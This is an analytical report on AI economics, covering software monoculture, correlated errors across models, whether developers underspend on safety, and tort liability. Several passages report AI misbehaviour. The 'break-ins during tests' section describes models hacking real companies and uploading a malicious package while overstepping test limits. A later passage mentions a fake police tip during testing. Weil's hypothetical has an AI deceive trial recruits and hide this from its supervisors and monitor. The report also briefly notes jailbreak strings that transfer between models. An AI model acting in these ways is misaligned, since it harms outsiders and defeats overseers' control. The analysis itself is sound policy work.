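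*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. By one estimate it cited, Windows ran on more than 97 percent of personal computers, so a worm that could take over one machine could take over nearly all of them. Each infected computer would then attack others, which were very likely to run Windows too.

The report distinguishes two defences, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a hospital's backup generator. It works well against random faults but not against an attack that succeeds on every copy. Diversity defends against such an attack by using different kinds of system that don't share the same flaw. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than 50 percent of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

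The publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft. The association wrote in its introduction that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that the danger may be even greater than in farming, the usual comparison, because attackers choose their targets rather than striking by chance as plant diseases do, and a system that everyone uses is a more attractive target.

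Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, also questioned whether computers running different versions and configurations of Windows were really the same.

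Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he noted that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. He thought one system set up by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew neither well. South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, but a company can realistically run only two or three operating systems, and "two is little better than one". A second system also gives an intruder another way in.

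Schneier also thought that quick patches helped keep worms from infecting everyone, but a patch protects only those who install it. Geer and colleagues had pointed out that the patch for the flaw the Slammer worm exploited was six months old when the worm struck.

Whether two systems are better than one depends on the harm in question. A second system adds its own flaws, which gives a company worried about a break-in reason to avoid it, but a government worried about every hospital failing at once has reason to want half of them to use a different system.

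### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checked updates had let the bad file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair the crashed computers by hand.

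Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospital networks from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the services whose downtime they could measure, most recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

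*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an estimate by the insurance services company Parametrix, found that the failure affected 125 of America's 500 largest companies, including all six airlines. The airlines lost an average of $143 million each, compared with about $6 million for each manufacturer.

The CrowdStrike outage supports Geer and colleagues in one respect, since Mac and Linux computers kept working. But their 50 percent limit would not have prevented it, because CrowdStrike had only about 15 percent of its market, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Market share is a poor measure of the risk of a shared failure if a vendor's customers include every large airline.

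The failure also complicates the case for quick patching. Slammer spread because too many people had put off an update, while the computers of CrowdStrike's customers crashed because they all received one at once. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main Falcon program, but not on the rapid updates that caused the crash. CrowdStrike promised to release these updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. A staged release gives some of the benefit of diversity without a second supplier, because customers run different versions of the software for a few hours or days.

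### Why correlation matters

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and more than 20 fail in fewer than one year in 500. The other firms can take over the work of those that fail.

If all 1,000 firms instead depend on one model with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the average is still ten failures a year. But now all 1,000 firms fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99. Each firm's own risk is unchanged, so no firm would notice the difference from its own records.

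Dividing the firms equally between two models makes a large failure more likely but a total failure less likely. The benefit is smaller if the models tend to fail together. The last row of the table assumes that when one model fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

| How the firms are supplied | Average failures a year | Chance that at least 500 fail together | Chance that all 1,000 fail together |
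|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own system | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| All use one model | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Half use each of two unrelated models | 10 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Half use each of two related models | 10 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The same figures apply to a firm that keeps a second model as a backup. An unrelated backup cuts the firm's chance of having no working model from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, while a related one cuts it only to 0.5 percent.

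### Businesses that share a model

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses' use of AI is concentrated among a few *foundation models*, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It describes several ways one of these models could fail all its users at once. A new version might start giving false answers to a certain kind of question, someone might find a security hole in the software that runs the model, or a regulator might order the developer to withdraw it. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product on the public market that covers the combined loss.

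They suggest that businesses arrange a second supplier that is "real rather than nominal". A company that buys its customer service software and coding assistant from different vendors may still depend on the same model for both.

Businesses have too little reason to pay for a real alternative, because part of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that 1,000 firms all use one model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. Each firm that goes down loses $1,000 for every firm that is down, including itself, because its suppliers and competitors can't fill the gap. A common failure would then cost each firm $1 million. If one firm switches to an unrelated model that is equally reliable, its expected loss falls by about $9,900 a year. The other firms' combined expected loss falls by about the same amount, because one fewer firm would go down in a common failure. If switching costs $15,000 a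 year, the firm will stay where it is, even though switching would reduce total expected losses by nearly $20,000 a year.

Leung and colleagues note that developers won't accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build, so customers bear much of the loss. A developer may therefore not take all of it into account, even though its customers would be angry.

### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

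A second supplier should help more when a model becomes unavailable than when it makes a mistake. If one developer's servers go down or it withdraws a model, a rival's model will probably keep working, unless both depend on the same cloud company. But if a model gives bad advice or misses a flaw in a program, the rival's model might do the same, because developers train on much of the same public text.

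Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

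Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing models within and across companies is more informative. In the set of 71 models, when two models from the same company were both wrong, they gave the same answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy made a bigger difference, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A customer that switches between two leading developers may therefore gain less diversity than one that switches to a weaker model.

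Later studies mostly agree that errors are correlated, but not on how strongly:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies and found an average correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. It used only 41 questions and warns that the size of the figure is unstable.
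- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 among eight models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, which performed best. This is the clearest exception to the pattern of better models erring more alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events, but this figure is less informative than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because every model's error includes the same outcome, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. For instance, if half the events happened and the models guessed independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.86.

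Using different models can reduce failures even if their faults are not fully independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether different AI agents make independent faults when writing the same program. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). That paper also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. Voting could not fix a mistake in the specification, since every version would follow it.

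Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers using AI models to choose whom to interview for the same job. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If they all used one model, the same 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When they used different models, about 20 percent got none, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if each employer chose independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models helped, although the employers' choices were still far from independent.

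Company names are thus a poor guide to diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the models' behaviour instead. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one did help. A business would have to repeat such comparisons whenever a developer updated its model.

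A deliberate attack designed for one model can also work on others. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed strings of text to defeat the safeguards of small open models and found that the strings often worked on commercial models. They were more effective against OpenAI's models than against Claude, possibly because the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. These models are long out of date, so the experiment is evidence that attacks can transfer, but not of how often they do now.

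### When the better model makes everyone worse off

Sharing a model can cause harm even if the model never fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own interviewer or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, but the two would hire better people if neither used it.

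Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. An interviewer ranks them correctly 40 percent of the time and otherwise at random, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 55 percent of the time and otherwise at random. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | The other firm uses an interviewer | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses an interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
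| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44 percent if both use interviewers. If the algorithm ranks a bad candidate first, the second firm works from the same mistaken list, whereas a second interviewer would assess the remaining candidates independently.

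The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a similar hiring market. Kim and colleagues' simulated employers also did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors. Monoculture is therefore less of a concern when it slightly lowers the average quality of decisions than when, as with hospitals, a simultaneous failure does far more harm than the same failures spread over time.

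### More developers or fewer?

This concern is in tension with one of the arguments about racing. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe was lower with two developers than with three. But if two developers split the market equally, a failure at either would affect half of all users, compared with a fifth if five did.

Adding developers protects the public from common errors only if their models fail independently. If five companies train on the same text and their models have the same blind spots, the race has more competitors but the public gets little of that protection. The public would still be better protected from outages and withdrawn models. A dominant developer also loses more business from a widespread failure than a small one does, so it has more reason to prevent such a failure, at least where customers can see the fault.

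Businesses can also get some diversity without more frontier AI companies. They can test a new version on part of their work before adopting it everywhere, keep an older or simpler model as a backup, or train staff to work without AI. A paper procedure doesn't share a model's weaknesses. But keeping staff in practice costs money, and a hospital that pays for it also benefits neighbouring hospitals, which won't have to take its patients if its AI fails.

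## Do developers in fact spend too little?

The case that AI developers underinvest in safety rests mostly on economic models. Checking it against developers' behaviour would require knowing how much they spend, how much a little more spending would lower the risk, and how much harm that would prevent. A few figures exist for current spending, but estimates of the other two are little more than guesses.

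### What would count as evidence

A developer spends too little on safety if the next dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm. The share of its budget that goes to safety isn't enough to establish this. One percent would be plenty if its models were nearly harmless, or if nobody knew how to make them safer. Even 50 percent could be too little if the other half paid for something that might kill millions of people.

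For catastrophes, that bar is low. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Another $1 billion of safety spending would be worthwhile for society if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that costly by about 0.006 percentage points. Some unfunded project would plausibly do that, but nobody could measure so small a change. Extra money might also achieve less than expected, because skilled researchers may be scarcer than money and some safety research also makes models more capable, which could bring the danger closer.

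*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what extra safety work might achieve. A single developer begins with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research, 50 percent in capability research and 45 percent serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research until the safety share reaches 14.8 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety research early, when it can still reduce all the later dangers, lowers the chance to 51 percent. Either way, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

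By those figures, 5 percent is far too little. But Gan assumed both the 5 percent and the effectiveness of safety research, so the model can't establish that a real developer would get the same return.

### What developers disclose

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week, leaves out staff, and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

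Gan collects estimates of how developers divide their spending on computing power, and adds limits worked out from Anthropic's accounts:

| Developer and period | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development, as a share of computing costs | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The same | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same | About 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Everything except paying customers, as a share of computing costs | At least 62% |
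| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | The same | At least 73% |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Safety, as a share of research and development computing | About 6% |

The limits from Anthropic's accounts include computing power used by free users and by the company itself, so they don't show exactly how much went to research, but they do show that Anthropic could expand safety research a good deal without turning paying customers away. Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than 64 percent of computing power, a developer loses less by shifting computing power to safety from capability research than from serving customers.

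Public targets have been much higher than 6 percent. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its computing power more than fivefold to reach a third. However, neither target is an estimate of the level at which costs and benefits balance.

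Staff numbers are even less useful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic has grown from a group of researchers concerned mainly with safety to more than 5,000 employees, but that total doesn't separate out those who work on safety. Even a separate count would be hard to interpret, because an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its safety.

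No comparable figure for safety's share of computing power at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI appears to be public. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI developers. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as how computing power is divided.

Developers also publish accounts of their safety work, but these mostly list activities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, records that in April 2026 the company met its goals of choosing and starting two "moonshot" research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither entry shows how much safer the company's models became.

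Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the company's public-benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of harms from AI, also objects that Anthropic's prospectus describes shareholders' possible losses from AI but not the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. This omission is normal for a prospectus and isn't evidence of carelessness. But it illustrates an externality well, because securities law requires a company to describe its investors' possible losses in great detail, but not other people's.

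### What experts think

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70 percent thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in a 2016 survey. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The question was about society as a whole, so a respondent might have wanted universities or governments, rather than developers, to do more. Grace and colleagues also didn't ask how much more priority the research should get, or what to give up in exchange.

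More recent evidence comes from Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The debates included whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train them at all.

This is evidence both for and against underinvestment. If the staff can't make a model safe enough to release, safety work has fallen behind capability. But holding back a finished model is a costly safety investment, though it doesn't remove the danger. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce faults into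 later ones. Anthropic also says its ability to measure alignment may decline.

Outside critics are harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Neither people who have left AI companies in protest nor employees who own shares are a representative sample.

### The break-ins during tests

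All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 happened during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

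Other developers had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

Each break-in required both a test machine that was wrongly connected to the internet and a model that acted recklessly. The connection seems to reflect too little care. Isolating a test machine is an old and cheap precaution, and checking that it can't reach the internet takes far less work than training a model. Monitoring was poor too, since Anthropic took about seven months to learn of the earliest break-in. Several companies let their models out in this way, so a single engineer's mistake doesn't explain much.

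The models' recklessness is a harder problem. Nobody knows how to train it out reliably, so a larger budget might not have prevented it. But Anthropic had warned of it in its system cards, and a cheap barrier around a model is more valuable when the model has a known fault that nobody can fix.

It is less clear that commercial pressure caused the lapses. The UK AI Security Institute sells nothing and is not competing with AI developers, yet it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the July test that ended in attacks on real people. People across the field may have been overconfident about test environments, whatever their incentives.

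Incident counts are also a poor way to rank companies, because a developer with nothing to report may not have looked. Anthropic found its cases by searching its records. Counts of smaller lapses have the same problem. According to the investor platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that it had once used models without the safeguards it requires against biological risks. It fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but admitted that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Here too, the company had a precaution and failed to apply it, which reflects a lack of care more than a lack of research.

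### Why developers might already spend enough

A developer has strong commercial reasons to make its models safe. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files won't keep one that deletes them, and switching to a competitor is often easy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes Anthropic's revenue growth of 45 percent in three months as disappointing, and connects it with a period when the practical quality of its models suffered. Customers who leave that quickly over quality would presumably also leave over serious accidents.

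Safety work can also make a product better. OpenAI researchers developed a way of training models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make the models more truthful and less toxic. In a 2022 study, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Work of this kind pays for itself, so a developer has no reason to underinvest in it.

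Anthropic's own value also gives its shareholders a reason to pay for safety. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and later fell closer to $1 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out $1 trillion, shareholders should be willing to spend $1 billion to reduce its chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. The company has enough cash to do so, since Mowshowitz puts its reserves at $131 billion.

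Some developers may care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make the company sound normal. If so, Anthropic may do more for safety than the filing suggests, but it also seems to expect investors to dislike such sacrifices.

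These are good reasons to doubt that developers neglect safety altogether, but weaker reasons to think they do enough about catastrophes. The training that made models more pleasant to use also made them more profitable, whereas a plan for containing a runaway model attracts no customers. In the example, a $1 billion precaution must cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points to be worth buying for shareholders, but only by 0.006 points to be worth buying for society. A profitable, well-run company would leave out a precaution at that price if it cut the risk by an amount between those two figures.

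Another problem with reputation is that developers share it. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry, and treats this as a collective action problem. Suppose an accident at one of three equal companies would cost each of them $300 billion in market value. When deciding whether to prevent the accident, that company would count only its own $300 billion loss, although the industry would lose $900 billion.

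A joint body could make each company take the others' losses into account. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards organisation without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan suggests they see a common interest in one another's conduct.

### Safety in the supply chain

Tsoy analyzes how far the profit motive leads a provider to prevent everyday errors. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give wrong advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much more training to do with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. The firms pay for any accidents, but the provider still benefits from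 safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

Each firm wants the total amount of safety training, measured in useful data, to reach

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here β measures how quickly errors fall as training data grows, b is the cost of the errors that training can remove, λ is the price of a unit of data, and A is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. The provider's work counts towards the target. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

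A firm with an error-prone chatbot has higher costs and loses business to its rivals. From the industry's point of view, much of that business only moves from one firm to another. Competing firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. More competition doesn't always mean more safety, though. Adding firms lowers each firm's target, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs, but it lowers the industry's most profitable level by an even larger proportion. Tsoy's formulas give the following results when β is 1, where similarity runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones:

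| Market | Firms' target compared with the most profitable level for the industry | Firms' target compared with the best level for market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, similarity 0.5 | 15% higher | 13% lower |
| Five firms, similarity 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| Five firms, similarity 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

Market welfare here means the industry's profits plus what consumers gain from its products. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms in the last row may still be doing too little for the public.

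The provider is more likely to do too little safety training. It pays for the training before it bargains, then receives only part of the extra profit the training brings the firms. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and the value of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of data. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the provider will do about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it will do even less. The firms would all gain by paying it to do more, but each bargains separately.

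Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so this is the part of the model that applies to them. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, whose reputation doesn't suffer when its AI model fails. Real developers compete, and news reports name them when their models fail, so they may underspend by less than in Tsoy's model. The model also leaves out catastrophes.

### How the evidence differs by type of harm

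The evidence of underinvestment is weak for everyday errors that harm customers. Customers notice these errors, and developers lose sales over them. The shortfall that Tsoy predicts for providers is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The evidence of too little care is better for accidents that harm outsiders. In the 2026 break-ins, several developers missed a cheap precaution, and the victims were companies that had no part in the tests. This evidence is direct and doesn't depend on any estimate of the chance of disaster. But it comes from a handful of cases, and it supports conclusions about carelessness in running tests more strongly than conclusions about the size of safety budgets.

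The risk of catastrophe is the strongest reason to suspect underinvestment, but it is also the reason with the least data to confirm it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. That estimate is hard to reconcile with spending 6 percent of research computing on safety, unless Amodei thinks spending more would achieve little or would let a less careful rival get ahead. The second explanation has some support. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and industry insiders told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company in that position may be spending a sensible amount for itself but far too little for everyone else. Estimating the shortfall would require measuring what a larger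 safety budget achieves, for instance by having outside evaluators compare a developer's failure rates before and after it doubled the share it spends on safety.

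## Would legal liability make developers more careful?

If developers spend too little on safety because outsiders bear most of the harm, the obvious remedy is to make developers compensate those outsiders. A developer that expects to owe damages for an accident will take precautions that cost less than the damages they avert. Moore points out that regulators don't have to work out the best precaution, because the company that will have to pay makes that decision.

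A tax on risk would follow similar logic, but Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains why damages may suit AI better. A government can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate how much each ton adds to climate change, even though nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody can say how much danger a given decision in an AI laboratory adds, but investigators could often trace an accident to a particular system.

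### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a developer pay only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay no matter how careful it was.

Now suppose the accident in the invented example would cost outsiders $50 billion, and the developer could pay that amount. As before, the yearly risk is 2 percent, and the first $250 million of safety spending halves it.

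| Rule | Yearly safety spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected yearly harm | Developer's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | nothing | 2% | $1 billion | nothing |
| Negligence, court expects $100 million of precautions | $100 million | 1.4% | $714 million | $100 million |
| Negligence, court expects $250 million of precautions | $250 million | 1% | $500 million | $250 million |
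| Strict liability | $250 million | 1% | $500 million | $750 million |

A negligence rule makes developers as careful as strict liability does if courts require the right amount of care. But a court that knows only about established precautions may require too little, and the developer will then do no more than that. Weil prefers strict liability partly for this reason. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions nobody has tried. The court also doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means for such a technical product.

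The rules also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. Under negligence, a developer that spends $250 million on precautions would gain by releasing a model that earns it $400 million, even though precautions and accidents together cost $750 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the accidents, so it would not release the model.

Deterring a model's release through strict liability may be a mistake if the model is very useful to other people. Suppose it does $2 billion of harm, earns its developer $1 billion and is worth another $3 billion to everyone else. The developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it under strict liability, and so would hold it back, although society would gain $2 billion from its release. Weil would rather subsidise useful AI directly than excuse developers from paying for accidents. That could work in principle,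 but a government would have to judge which models to subsidise.

### How software companies avoided liability

Software companies have mostly disclaimed responsibility for the safety of their products, arguing that liability would chill innovation. Moore sets out the opposing case that the developer is the least-cost avoider, since it can fix a flaw once, while thousands or millions of customers would each have to guard against it. Programming languages that prevent common memory errors have existed for decades, yet companies still write software in C, which doesn't prevent them. This is a good reason to think liability would have improved security, but software companies have faced so little of it that nobody knows by how much.

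Strict liability doesn't require perfection or imply blame. American banks, for example, had to refund card fraud even though they couldn't prevent all of it. This answers one objection to software liability, which is that nobody can write flawless code. The objection also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, because nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe.

Another objection is that small firms couldn't afford the risk, but a law could exempt every company except those that spend billions of dollars on computing power. Even then, a developer might pass the cost on to small firms by requiring businesses that use its AI to reimburse it for any damages. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model state law that would void such contracts and ban liability waivers and forced arbitration.

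Disclaimers are less of an obstacle to liability when an accident harms outsiders, who haven't agreed to them. A hospital that buys an AI agent may sign away its own right to sue, but not that of a stranger whose computers the agent attacks.

The last objection is that open-source programmers might stop volunteering if they could be liable for bugs. Moore finds this unconvincing, because liability rules already apply to open-source software inside products such as cars. Also, the most capable open AI models come mainly from companies, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

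Open release creates a separate problem because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests considering strict liability for malicious use of models that developers release openly or fail to protect from theft. It notes that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after its announcement. A developer facing that liability might well stop releasing its best models openly. But American courts might struggle to collect from a Chinese developer, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce foreign judgments would be practical. Businesses and criminals could then use Chinese models instead.

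### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has, so Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe after they cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces them into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards each victim $20 million in *punitive damages*, on top of damages for the victim's own loss.

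According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay about as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause. An award of $2 billion achieves this only if a near miss is certain. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the system will cause a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the developer will expect to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up for that, the court would have to divide the $2 billion by the chance of such a lawsuit:

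| Chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion |

At 10 percent, the award is already as large as the claim that Trout thought would probably bankrupt Mistral or Cohere. At 1 percent, few companies could pay it. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are.

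Some near misses also cause little loss that anyone could sue over. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. Such an incident may reveal a serious fault in a model without leading to a large claim.

A developer could also respond by preventing the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Lawyers would then have to argue about that link, as well as how likely the catastrophe is and how much harm it would do.

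A jury might get the chance of catastrophe badly wrong. If it estimated 0.2 percent and the true figure were 0.02 percent, the award would be ten times too high. Weil replies that any safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is fair, but a rough estimate is enough for many policies. A regulator can require companies to isolate their test machines without knowing whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.02 percent.

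American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. They are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the victims' losses, and the $2 billion in Weil's example is 200 times those losses. In 2003, the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the victims' losses would be constitutional. An award of nine times the losses in Weil's example would be $90 million. A legislature could remove the requirement for malice or recklessness more easily than it could get around a constitutional limit.

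### Making the developer alone liable

Even when a model has clearly caused harm, its developer and the business using it may each blame the other. A law can avoid this dispute by *channelling* liability, which means making one party pay regardless of who was at fault. Trout finds that this works best with insurance, and would focus the insurance on a few major developers and the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude.

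Channelling makes it easier for victims to get paid, but it gives the businesses that use AI less reason to be careful. A power company that let an agent control its network without safeguards might owe nothing for a resulting blackout. One alternative is *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any company that shares responsibility. The Future of Life Institute proposes this in a second model law, which would treat frontier models as products. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, falls between the two approaches. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business using an AI system could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the victim could still sue the business for misusing the system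 or changing it without permission.

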